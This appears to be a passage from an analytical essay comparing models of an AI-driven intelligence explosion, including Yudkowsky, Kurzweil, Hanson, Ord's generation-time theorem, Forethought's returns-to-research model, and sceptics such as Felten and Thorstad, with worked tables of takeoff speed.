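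Yudkowsky goes further and claims that the past almost rules out a gentle outcome. He argues that if research were difficult enough to prevent an explosion among AI researchers, human researchers should have made less than exponential progress. The table above supports him if research effort was constant, but only the speed of each brain was. Yudkowsky himself notes that Intel put exponentially growing amounts of money and researchers' time into each new generation of chips.

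Two hypothetical histories could have the same Moore's law curve, with chip speed doubling every 18 months, but lead to different growth once AI systems do the research. In the first, research effort doubles every three years, so each doubling of total effort produces two doublings of speed. If all further effort then came from AI researchers running on the chips, speed would go to infinity in finite time. In the second, effort doubles every year, so each doubling produces only two-thirds of a doubling in speed. If AI researchers took over in the same way, growth would eventually fall below exponential. Yudkowsky believes the real history resembles the first, because computing power grew faster than Intel's investment. That may be correct, but it depends on the returns to research, which can't be determined from the Moore's law curve alone.

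### Kurzweil's smooth takeoff

Kurzweil knows that his graph doesn't show one constant, the fixed capacity of human intelligence. In his 2001 essay, a thousand enhanced scientists would make themselves more intelligent still, because their intelligence would be "no longer of fixed capacity". Once they were a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, he writes, an hour would bring a century of progress.

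That figure comes from the speed alone, since a million hours is about 114 years, and it leaves out the millionfold gain in intelligence. So the most extreme passage in the essay is conservative by its own assumptions, yet it describes progress far faster than anything his formula produces.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, under the heading "Runaway AI", Kurzweil accepts that AI systems could improve their own design in ever shorter cycles, but argues that this would not begin with a machine of merely human intelligence. A hundred people taken from a shopping mall, he says, would not get very far at improving human intelligence, even with the design in front of them. This is a reasonable argument against expecting an explosion on the day a machine passes a Turing test. It is much weaker against an AI trained to do AI research, because the relevant comparison would then be with a hundred AI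 researchers.

Kurzweil's remark that superintelligence would keep Moore's law going is a better argument for a smooth curve. If exponential progress has always needed exponentially growing effort, as it did at Intel, there will eventually be too few human researchers to sustain it. AI systems could supply the missing effort, and the only effect visible on the graph might be that progress doesn't slow down. But the curve would keep the same slope only if the supply of AI research grew about as fast as human research used to. Kurzweil gives no reason to expect this, and developers can copy software much more quickly than universities can train engineers.

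### Hanson's jumps between exponentials

Hanson also expects the trend to break, but thinks another exponential will follow. He fitted a few exponential growth modes to estimates of world economic output over the last two million years. Sandberg reports that this matched the data better than a single hyperbola.

| Growth mode | Doubling time of the economy | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|
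| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

Within each mode the growth rate was roughly constant, and the change to the next mode took less time than one doubling in the old mode. If the next jump is similar in size to the last two, the new doubling time will be between 9 and 16 days. In 2008 Hanson forecast a doubling time of a week to a month, after a transition lasting a few years at most. He thought the jump might already be due and would be substantially overdue in another century.

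Two ratios are weak evidence for forecasting a third, and no one recorded the output of the hunter-gatherer economy. The forecast also depends on the present economy's doubling time. Yudkowsky cites a figure of about 15 years, which would lengthen Hanson's estimate of the next doubling time to between three and five weeks. Yudkowsky objects that an outside view should not yield such specific numbers, and I find it hard to disagree.

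But Hanson also proposes a mechanism that does not depend on the historical pattern. Factories can build machines as fast as customers will pay for them, while people take about twenty years to grow up. Once machines can replace skilled workers, the workforce can grow as fast as factories can produce hardware. In one of his models, this makes the economy double in months, even though he does not assume that technology improves any faster. The trend could therefore break sharply without recursive self-improvement.

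Yudkowsky thinks Hanson picked the least important change, which is running more minds. The same computing power could instead run faster, larger or better-designed minds, and Yudkowsky expects more from each of these, since nobody would replace a human engineer with ten chimpanzees. He admits that he can't put numbers on them and says only that they all point towards faster growth than Hanson predicts. Hanson replied that leaving something out of a model doesn't mean treating it as negligible. He had also argued during the debate that people should distrust new abstractions that haven't yet proved useful on familiar problems.

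Hanson's method has the advantage that others can check it against data. But it provides only one reason to expect the next mode to be exponential, which is that earlier modes were, and human brains drove all of those. If growth stayed exponential within each mode partly because those brains ran at a constant speed, Hanson's extrapolation has the same weakness as Kurzweil's.

### Four thresholds that need not coincide

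"AI taking over the research" could mean at least four things, though people often speak of it as a single event.

AI systems doing the research might mean the first AI with the ability of a human researcher. That AI would change very little by itself, since Solomonoff estimated that several thousand creative scientists and engineers were behind the progress of computer science. It might also cost more to run than a person. It would matter because of the copies that came after it.

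Full automation means AI systems can do every task in AI research without human help. It does not require human-level ability in other fields, so it could come before an AI that matches people in general. Solomonoff expected machines to be able to work usefully on improving themselves some years before they reached near-human problem-solving ability.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a third threshold, the crossover, beyond which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from people's work on it. This could happen before full automation, if AI did most of the research while people still chose the experiments. It could also happen afterwards. If a company had an AI that could do every research task but only enough hardware to run a few copies, thousands of human researchers would still contribute more.

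Lastly, growth accelerates only if the returns to research are high enough that each round of improvement makes the next one proportionally quicker. That depends on how hard the research is, and the returns may have been high enough for decades or may never be. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* therefore treats this question separately from what happens when AI research is automated. If the returns are too low, full automation brings a burst of progress that then fades, and even with high returns, progress has to wait for people if AI can do only part of the work.

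Solomonoff's equations show how far apart the thresholds can be. The first human-level machine adds about a ten-thousandth to the research community. In his main case, AI overtakes the human contribution a little more than five years after the start, and the infinity point comes nearly six years after that. Human researchers keep working throughout, so research is never fully automated. Growth accelerates from the beginning only because he assumed high enough returns.

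A smooth graph may not show that such a threshold is near. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares these thresholds to the point at which a nuclear reaction begins to sustain itself. Adding uranium to a pile smoothly raises the number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if that number is below one and grows if it is above one, though nothing special happens to the uranium at the crossing point. The supplement adds that nobody knows where the equivalent points lie for AI. That uncertainty is a good reason both not to take comfort from a steady trend and not to claim that a threshold is close.

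The first human-made chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, also shows that crossing a threshold does not determine how fast growth will be afterward. Each neutron in the pile produced 1.0006 new ones on average, but the reaction took two minutes to double because a small share of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products. Yudkowsky notes that it would have doubled every tenth of a second if the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own.

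## How soon would self-improving growth leave the old trend behind?

Suppose chip speeds double every 18 months until the researchers begin to run on the chips they are improving. From then on, under the equation dy/dt = e^y in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, chip speed follows a hyperbola:

s = 1/(1 − t/26)

Here s is speed relative to the start, t is the number of months since the change, and 26 is 18/ln 2, rounded. Under the old trend, s would have been 2^(t/18).

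| Months since the change | Old trend | New trend |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| 6 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 18 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 24 | 2.5 | 13 |
| 25 | 2.6 | 27 |
| just under 26 | 2.7 | infinite |

The self-improving curve and the old trend are almost the same for the first half-year. If chips typically deviate from their trend by about a quarter in a year, the self-improving curve takes about 14 months to exceed the old trend by that much. By then, more than half the time until it becomes infinite has passed. It reaches twice the old trend after 20 months, ten times after 25, and a hundred times about three days before it becomes infinite.

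The growth rate gives an earlier warning than the level. On the new curve, the doubling time implied by the slope after t months is 18 − 0.69t months, so it falls below 14 months after half a year and below 10 after a full year. But estimating a slope requires comparing two noisy measurements, which makes the growth rate a less reliable signal than the level.

If researchers instead get faster chips only when a whole doubling is complete, with successive doublings taking 18, 9, 4.5 months and so on, chip speed reaches infinity at month 36. At month 24, the chips are only twice as fast as at the start, compared with 13 times as fast under the smooth formula. Both versions assume the same research difficulty and differ only in how long researchers wait for the results, but this delay determines whether the curve can reach infinity at all.

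### How returns to research set the pace

In the worked case research never gets harder. Eighteen months of thinking doubles the speed of the chips however fast they already are. To let the difficulty change, we can go back to the general equation

dA/dt = kA^p

where A is some measure of AI capability and p is the growth exponent. The worked case has p = 2.

To find out when such a curve reaches infinity, add up the time it spends on each small gain. That time is the size of the gain divided by the rate of growth at that point, so the total is

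t* = ∫ dA/(kA^p)

taken from the starting level to infinity. The sum is finite whenever p is above 1. Ord calls this the blow-up condition, and it works for any rule that makes growth depend on A, with the rule put in place of kA^p.

The value of p for AI research depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains this with a toy model in which progress consists of research papers. At first the hardware runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, a slowdown that Forethought calls a fizzle. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three last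 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

Research gets harder in both cases, but the outcome depends on whether the number of papers needed grows faster than the number of researchers writing them. The threshold is a factor of exactly two per doubling.

Forethought summarises this with the returns to research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Write E for that effort, so that A is proportional to E^r. With hardware fixed, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers, so E grows at a rate proportional to A. If working in parallel carries no penalty, these two relations combine to give

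p = 2 − 1/r

and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At r = 1 the doubling time stays the same forever.

The table starts every case with a first doubling that takes six months. Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as efficient.

| r | p | Gain after one year | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 3.4 times | 7 years | 27 years |
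| 1 | 1 | 4.0 times | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 4.4 times | 9 weeks | 38 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | 5.8 times | 8 days | 20 months |

After a year, the fastest case is less than twice as far along as the slowest. The cases r = 1 and r = 1.2 differ by only about 10%, although the first is an ordinary exponential and the second goes to infinity after 55 months. No one can measure software efficiency precisely enough to detect that difference. An estimate that Forethought cites for language models gives a range of 5 to 14 months for the doubling time.

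As r becomes very large, p approaches 2 and each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in the worked case. Using the series 18, 9, 4.5 as a forecast therefore assumes infinite returns. Returns would be infinite only if a constant research effort could have sustained Moore's law, and Intel's effort was not constant.

The initial pace matters about as much as r. In one of Forethought's examples, software efficiency is already doubling every month when AI first automates all of the research. With r = 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. This counts as a fizzle, but the software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in ten months. For about the first year and a half, it also stays ahead of the r = 2 explosion in the table, which begins with a six-month doubling. With r = 3 and the same fast start, the next doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

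It seems very unlikely that r would be exactly 1 by chance, but Forethought suggests that people might hold it there. Governments and companies could put up obstacles when progress felt too fast and remove them when it felt too slow, much as many countries tightened and loosened lockdowns as Covid cases rose and fell. The resulting exponential growth would have a political cause, and it would last only as long as people could slow progress down.

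### The same model in economists' terms

Economists reach the same equation from a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ measures how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort, since twice as many people working at the same time usually produce less than twice as much. The positive exponent β represents ideas becoming harder to find. If L stays constant, A grows more slowly than an exponential. According to Jones, real economies grew exponentially because the number of people did too.

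AI changes the model because software can supply the researchers. If C is the amount of hardware and A is the efficiency of the software, the number of AI researchers is C·A. Putting this in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

So p is 1 + λ − β, and with hardware fixed, a singularity requires λ to be larger than β. (Ord uses the letter r for this exponent, while Forethought uses it for the returns to research.) When λ is 1, β equals 1/r and the two versions are the same.

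The duplication penalty can change the answer greatly. With r = 2 (β = 0.5), lowering λ from 1 to 0.6 reduces p from 1.5 to 1.1, and the ten doublings in the table take 45 months instead of 20. If λ is 0.4, every doubling takes longer than the last and there is no explosion. The value of λ is particularly important because fully automated research would add enormous numbers of researchers at once.

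Hardware growth would help sustain progress. If the stock of chips doubled every year, with no duplication penalty, software efficiency would settle into doubling about every five months even with r = 0.7, because the growing number of AI researchers would make up for the growing difficulty of the work. A fizzle in the strict sense, where progress dies away, requires both low returns and a halt in chip supply.

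Ord notes that A measures efficiency in these equations, so they describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He treats the result as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making themselves smarter and would presumably do so when that was more useful. That seems fair within the model, but the result is a lower bound only if the equation's exponents are right.

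### When AI does only part of the research

Everything so far has AI doing all of the research from the first day. In practice companies will automate it piece by piece. Suppose a project takes 100 days of work, and AI can do 90 of those days' work in no time at all. People still need ten days for the rest, so the project can go at most ten times as fast. In general, if AI does a share f of the work at negligible cost in time and the rest takes as long as before, the speed-up is at most

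1/(1 − f)

Automating half of the work can at most double the pace. Going from 98% to 99% automation also doubles the maximum pace, from 50 to 100 times the original. If the automated share rose by ten percentage points every year, the maximum speed-up would go from 1 to 2 in the first five years, from 2 to 5 in the next three, and from 5 to 10 in the ninth. Most of the acceleration would therefore come near the end, even though automation advanced at a steady pace. If AI did its share of the work ten times as fast as people instead of instantly, the speed-up at 90% automation would be about five.

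Forethought argues that as AI takes over other tasks, human researchers can spend all of their time on the ones that remain, so progress speeds up well before full automation. The bound already includes that benefit, but it could still be too strict, because research does not always need its tasks in fixed proportions. A team with unlimited free programming might run a hundred crude experiments instead of spending a month designing a careful one.

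Full automation might also have only a modest effect at first. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computing power used to train a leading AI system could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that the number would soon reach millions. But an early system might have to run for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. As software became more efficient, the computing time needed would fall and AI's share of the work would grow.

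Moravec wrote down a simple equation for a gradual change of this kind. People keep adding to knowledge at a constant rate of 1, and computers add to it in proportion to their power V:

dW/dt = 1 + V

Like the worked case, the model assumes that research never gets harder, since each addition to knowledge W multiplies computing power by the same factor. If people alone would have doubled computing power every 18 months, the growth looks like this:

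| Machines' contribution, relative to people's | Doubling time | Time left until infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.8 months | 10 years |
| 10% | 16.4 months | 5 years |
| 100% | 9 months | 18 months |
| 1,000% | 1.6 months | 2.5 months |

When machines contribute a tenth as much as people, the doubling time has fallen by less than 10%, which an analyst could easily miss. Halfway through the model's final decade, growth has barely departed from the old trend. By the self-improvement threshold, where machines start to contribute more than people, the doubling time has halved, but the curve has no kink or jump there.

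In Solomonoff's model, large differences in budget make much smaller differences in timing. Sandberg lists three cases. The model reaches infinity after about 11 years with the main budget, about four and a half years with ten times the main budget, and about 21 and a half years with a tenth of the main budget. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling prices soon make up for most of the missing money. Like the others, this result depends on returns staying high throughout.

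### Improvement that comes in rounds

All of these equations treat improvement as continuous. Ord argues that this hides the most important constraint on an explosion, which is that an AI system has to think of a better design, test it, train a successor and put it to work before the successor can improve anything. He calls the length of this cycle the generation time, a term already used in the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

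A microphone and a loudspeaker can form such a loop. The microphone picks up a sound, the speaker plays it louder, and the microphone picks up the louder sound. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound needs to cross the gap. These steps are too short for people to notice, so a smooth curve describes the rise well enough, but a step in AI research may last months or years.

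To see what the steps do to a hyperbola, let A start at 1 and let its growth be A², so that the continuous equation dA/dt = A² reaches infinity after one unit of time. Now let the same improvement arrive only at the end of each unit:

A(next) = A + A²

The successive values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. They grow as fast as a double exponential, but every value is finite. A stronger rule would only produce larger finite numbers, because any given number of rounds adds finitely many gains, each of finite size.

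The only way to reach infinity by a definite date is to fit infinitely many rounds in before it, so the rounds have to get shorter. Ord turns this into a theorem. If T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on are the lengths of the rounds, capability has a finite-time singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

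He calls the first condition the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who asked how a runner can complete infinitely many ever-shorter stretches of a race. The proof is short. If the total time is infinite, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, so capability is finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite number, capability never exceeds its starting level plus that number. When both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, and capability passes every finite level before then.

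Rounds of self-improvement can get shorter and shorter, approaching zero, and still take unlimited time in total. If they last 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, the total grows without limit, though very slowly. But if the first round takes half a year and each later round takes half as long as the last, all of them together take one year.

### Moravec's condition

Moravec had already found the borderline between growth that stays finite and growth that reaches a singularity by trying out equations in a computer algebra program. When he squared the logarithmic factor in dx/dt = x(1 + ln x), the equation behind Kurzweil's second derivation, he got a singularity. When he instead multiplied by a further logarithm of a logarithm, he got a triple exponential that stayed finite at every date. He could keep adding nested logarithms in this way to get closer to a singularity without producing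 one.

The same borderline applies to generations of machines. If a machine's speed determines how quickly it can design its successor, then to cross it the nth generation must be faster than the first by a factor of more than n·log(n)·log(log(n)), extended with as many further logarithms as one likes. Speeds that rise in proportion to n are too slow, but speeds that rise with n² are fast enough.

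Suppose the first generation of chips takes 18 months. If later generations are 2, 3, 4 and so on times as fast as the first, ten generations take 53 months, a thousand take 11 years and a million take less than 22 years. Each generation is faster than the last, but the total time grows without limit. If later generations are instead 4, 9, 16 and so on times as fast, infinitely many of them finish within 30 months. An explosion therefore doesn't need Moore's law to be exponential. But Ord points out that even this weaker requirement assumes designers can bring out new generations of chips as quickly as they can think of them.

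### What the theorem does not measure

Ord uses two extreme examples to show how sharply his conditions divide the cases. In one, the nth round lasts 1/n and each round multiplies A by 2^A, but there is no singularity because the rounds shrink slightly too slowly. In the other, there is a singularity even though the nth round adds only 1/n to A, since that round lasts 1/n^1.01.

The first curve looks more alarming than the second once the numbers are worked out. If both start at A = 1, then after four rounds, or about two units of time, the first has reached roughly 10^620 and the second has reached 3. The second goes to infinity only after about 100 units of time, and for most of that time it looks much like slow, steady growth. The theorem is correct, but whether a curve has a singularity is a poor guide to how soon it leaves the old trend.

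The theorem is more useful as a warning against inferring a singularity from falling doubling times. Ord defines a loop's doubling time as its generation time divided by the number of doublings each round achieves, so a one-second loop that doubles its input has the same doubling time as a two-second loop that quadruples it. If the rounds stay at six months but each one achieves more doublings than the last, the doubling time shrinks towards zero and the curve still never reaches infinity. Doubling times that keep falling therefore show only that growth is faster than exponential.

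For example, suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Someone who knows only the equation dA/dt = kA^p would conclude that p is above 1 and start calculating when capability will become infinite. Ord notes that the pattern also fits e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. Kurzweil printed a curve of this type by mistake in 2001.

Ord concludes that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity, because a singularity depends on what happens in all the later rounds. He therefore wants AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training. Generation times would be more informative than another doubling time, since they bear directly on how much faster the loop could still go.

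### A floor under the generation time

How long a round of self-improvement takes depends on what is being improved. Ord estimates that designing a successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips would take decades, while designing a better way to train models takes months and rewriting the software around a finished model can take seconds. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives a similar ranking, with the shortest delays in software, where developers have to train new models, and the longest in chip production, where manufacturers have to build new factories.

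Ord expects that an AI that rewrote its own wrapper every few seconds would quickly run out of improvements, because the wrapper is a small part of what makes a system good at research and the model inside would stay the same. Fast loops like this one can keep going only if the slower loops produce something new to improve. He thinks AI could shorten all of these loops considerably, but that each has some minimum length.

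If doublings can't get shorter than some minimum, growth can be super-exponential but can never become infinite in a finite time. The worked case can be repeated with a minimum of either six months or one month. The doublings again take 18, 9 and 4.5 months and so on until they reach the minimum, and the chips get faster only when each doubling is complete.

| Months since the change | Old trend | Six-month minimum | One-month minimum |
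|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| 48 | 6.3 | 32 | 262,144 |
| 60 | 10 | 128 | about a billion |

If rounds of improvement had no minimum length, the speed would be infinite at month 36. With a one-month minimum, it is only 64 times the starting speed at that point, but a year later the chips are still some 40,000 times faster than the old trend would have made them. A six-month minimum holds growth back much more, to about 13 times the old trend five years from the start. For predicting a takeoff, the length of the shortest possible round therefore matters far more than the fact that a minimum exists.

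### Ord's four phases

If every round of improvement multiplies capability by the same factor, and rounds can't get shorter than some minimum length, growth goes through four phases. In the first, people do nearly all the research and capability grows exponentially at the old rate. Then AI takes over more of the work and shortens the rounds, so the growth rate rises and the curve bends upwards on a logarithmic axis. Once rounds reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again, at a much higher machine-driven rate. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling, perhaps set by the chips or the training data, and the curve flattens as in any S-curve.

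The second phase is the only one that resembles the singularity models, and it can last for most of the time before the singularity they predict. Suppose rounds start at six months and each is 10% shorter than the last, which is Ord's example of a clean decline. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into 60 months. But if no round can take less than one month, they shorten for 50 months and then stay at one month. A hyperbola could fit the data well for four years and fail only when the rounds reached their minimum.

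The first three phases look much like one of Hanson's jumps from one exponential growth mode to another. Unlike Hanson, Ord has a reason beyond precedent to expect the next mode to be exponential. The weak point is his assumption of a constant gain per round. If each round achieves less than the one before, growth in the third phase is slower than exponential, and if the gains shrink early enough, the second phase may have little effect. Ord allows for other rules and says only that a constant gain looks quite plausible.

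He also doubts that the process will get that far. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. But he does not think this makes it safe. If AI merely made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before, while the people who have to understand and regulate the results would work no faster.

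A constant tenfold speed-up would also leave the old trend behind sooner than the hyperbola does. With doublings every 1.8 months instead of every 18, chips would be about 100 times as fast after a year, compared with less than twice as fast on the hyperbola in the first table. After two years, the figures would be about 10,000 and 13. The hyperbola would catch up less than an hour before it reached infinity. By the bound on partial automation, a tenfold speed-up could happen with people still doing the last tenth of the research.

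## Do diminishing returns and bottlenecks stop the acceleration?

A tenfold speed-up doesn't require a singularity, but it does require that adding researchers greatly speeds up research. Sceptics doubt this, arguing that discoveries get harder as a field matures, and that experiments, training runs and factories would limit progress however many AI researchers there were. Moore's law is the best-measured example of discoveries getting harder.

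### Harder ideas and a growing workforce

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the growth of several technologies with the research behind them. They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. For Moore's law, the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the transistor count of a chip kept doubling about every two years. An average researcher in 2014 therefore contributed one-eighteenth as much to the pace of progress as one in 1971.

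This growth in research effort does not by itself rule out an explosion, because transistor counts grew much faster. Over those 43 years, they doubled between 21 and 22 times, a roughly three-million-fold increase, while research effort doubled only a little over four times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of transistor counts, which makes the returns to research, r, about 5. Each doubling of transistor counts took only about 14% more research than the one before.

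Each doubling of chip speed takes 14% more work than the last. Better chips don't produce more engineers, so human research slows down if nobody supplies the extra work. But if AI researchers ran on the chips, a chip twice as fast could run twice as many of them. That is more than the 14% increase needed for the next doubling, so progress would accelerate.

The figures also support Yudkowsky's belief that Moore's law needed relatively little extra effort. Research effort doubled about every ten years in Bloom and colleagues' data, compared with every three years in the hypothetical history that led to a singularity.

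But AIs doing research might not be able to repeat this on their own. The spending Bloom and colleagues counted also paid for laboratories and equipment, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, an assessment by 22 researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. r would be lower if only the labour grew. Chips are also an unusually favourable case. Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the US economy as a whole imply an r of about a third, far too low for a self-sustaining loop.

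### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves offered an explanation of why research gets harder. They accepted that hardware might keep improving, but argued that human-level software would first require a scientific understanding of human thought. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow progress towards that understanding. The more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves thought that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the Singularity was near.

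Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain's design can't contain more information than the genome that specifies it. He put the genome at about 50 million bytes after compression, about half of which specifies the brain, and concluded that much of the brain's apparent complexity is repetition. He also denied that software improves slowly. His example, from a report by the US president's science advisers, was a production-planning problem that computers could solve 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors sped it up by a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms by a further factor of 43,000.

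The genome argument limits the length of the description needed for a brain, but not the time it takes to find one. Even a short computer program can be very hard to work out from its behaviour. Kurzweil's point about algorithms is stronger because it rests on a measurement, though the measurement covers a single planning problem, which can't represent software in general.

The complexity brake has mattered less for AI than Allen and Greaves expected, because developers trained language models on text without first understanding the brain. Their more general point, that a growing stock of knowledge takes longer to master, still holds, but AI systems should handle this problem better than people. Thorstad (2024), in the otherwise sceptical *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that artificial agents excel at maintaining large stocks of knowledge.

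### Is designing machines like playing chess?

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, doubted in 2018 that machine intelligence would grow faster than exponentially. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, he wrote that he knew of no theoretical reason to expect a literal singularity and that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows super-exponentially.

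The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected to Felten's premise in the comments, pointing out that the human population's growth rate had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Christiano agreed that growth rates can't rise forever, but he thought the useful question was whether technology leaves room for growth of 10% or 100% a year. He expected most people to call an increase that large a singularity. Felten's premise is therefore wrong about history, though almost everyone in the debate accepts his conclusion that nothing will literally become infinite.

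Felten then points out that exponential growth can be slow, as in a savings account that pays 1% interest and takes 70 years to double. Even Moore's law, at 60% a year, gave a roughly ten-billion-fold gain over five decades without fundamentally changing human life, because people find it hard to turn computing into things they value. This is a good argument against predicting social change directly from Kurzweil's graph. It applies less well to AI research, where people don't have to find a use for each improvement before it can contribute to the next one.

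His main evidence comes from chess, in the second post for CITP. Chess programs gained rating points in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, Felten reasons, a machine's rate of improvement might be proportional only to the logarithm of its intelligence, I:

dI/dt = log I

Intelligence would then grow roughly as T·log T, where T is time, which is barely faster than a straight line.

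But a chess rating is already a logarithm of playing strength, and at 60 points per doubling of computing power, the odds of winning rise with its square root. If research output behaved like those odds, the equation would be

dI/dt = √I

and intelligence would grow with the square of time. At 120 points per doubling it would be dI/dt = I, which is exponential growth. A straight line on the rating scale therefore doesn't favour Felten's equation unless research output behaves like a rating, and chess can't show whether it does.

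Felten admits that nobody can know for sure whether machine design resembles chess, but he finds the resemblance very plausible based on his work on computational complexity. He says the burden of proof is on people who predict an explosion. That is fair, and they would need to measure research output directly to meet it.

### Thorstad's five doubts

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, gives five reasons to doubt the strong claim that the general intelligence of AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the average human's.

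Thorstad first argues that sustained growth of this kind is so unusual that advocates need much better evidence than a showing that it is physically possible. To illustrate how much growth they need, he notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. By one measure, AI software already improves faster than that. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that better software alone halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability about every 4.5 months. At that pace, a thousandfold gain takes less than four years without any acceleration. But a thousandfold gain in efficiency may not amount to anything like a thousandfold gain in intelligence, which is the subject of Thorstad's last argument.

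Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares researchers to people fishing in a deep pond, who catch the easy fish first. US regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. AI researchers would face the same difficulty. Thorstad adds that even a small decline in productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. He is right, but the growth of an AI workforce would also compound, and models of the software explosion already include both effects.

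The parts of an algorithm that can't speed up limit the speed of the whole, just as the tasks that can't be automated limit partly automated research. Thorstad concludes that a single such bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. The acceleration would stop at some point, but research that settled at ten times its present pace would still transform the field.

He also points to physical constraints. Transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing in more of them makes chips overheat, and new semiconductor plants cost billions of dollars. These constraints make it harder to improve chips, but developers could still improve the software that runs on existing ones. This is one reason recent arguments for an explosion are mostly about software.

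Lastly, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. He cites Thompson and colleagues' findings on chess, Go and other tasks, which raise the same problem of scale as Felten's graph. He also notes that transistor counts rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and that it would be strange to call computers 33 million times more intelligent. The second point is persuasive, but the feedback loop doesn't depend on intelligence rising in proportion to computing power, because more efficient software also makes it possible to run more AI researchers of the same ability.

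However, running more copies of an AI may be a poor substitute for making each copy more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the standard model for implying that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's early work on GPT models. If that is as implausible as it sounds, extra copies contribute less than the model assumes. But improvements in each copy's ability would then contribute more, so the objection doesn't clearly favour either side.

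Thorstad is most convincing when he criticises the evidence earlier advocates offered. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was the difference between Alan Turing, who designed a computer, and an average person, who designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one observation from the early days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, can't show that high returns will last. Newer estimates use far more data, but they too describe returns at levels of ability that AI has already reached.

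### Estimating the returns to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in their 2025 report for Forethought, inferred r from the record of human researchers by comparing how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. Software progress is usually measured by the fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and effort by the number of researchers in the field. If software efficiency doubles every 9 months and research effort doubles every 12.6 months, r is 12.6 divided by 9, or 1.4.

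Efficiency in image recognition doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Epoch AI's fuller statistical analysis also gives a central estimate of 1.4. The table lists this estimate and the others Eth and Davidson collected.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning problems) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
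| Reinforcement learning, by data needed | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

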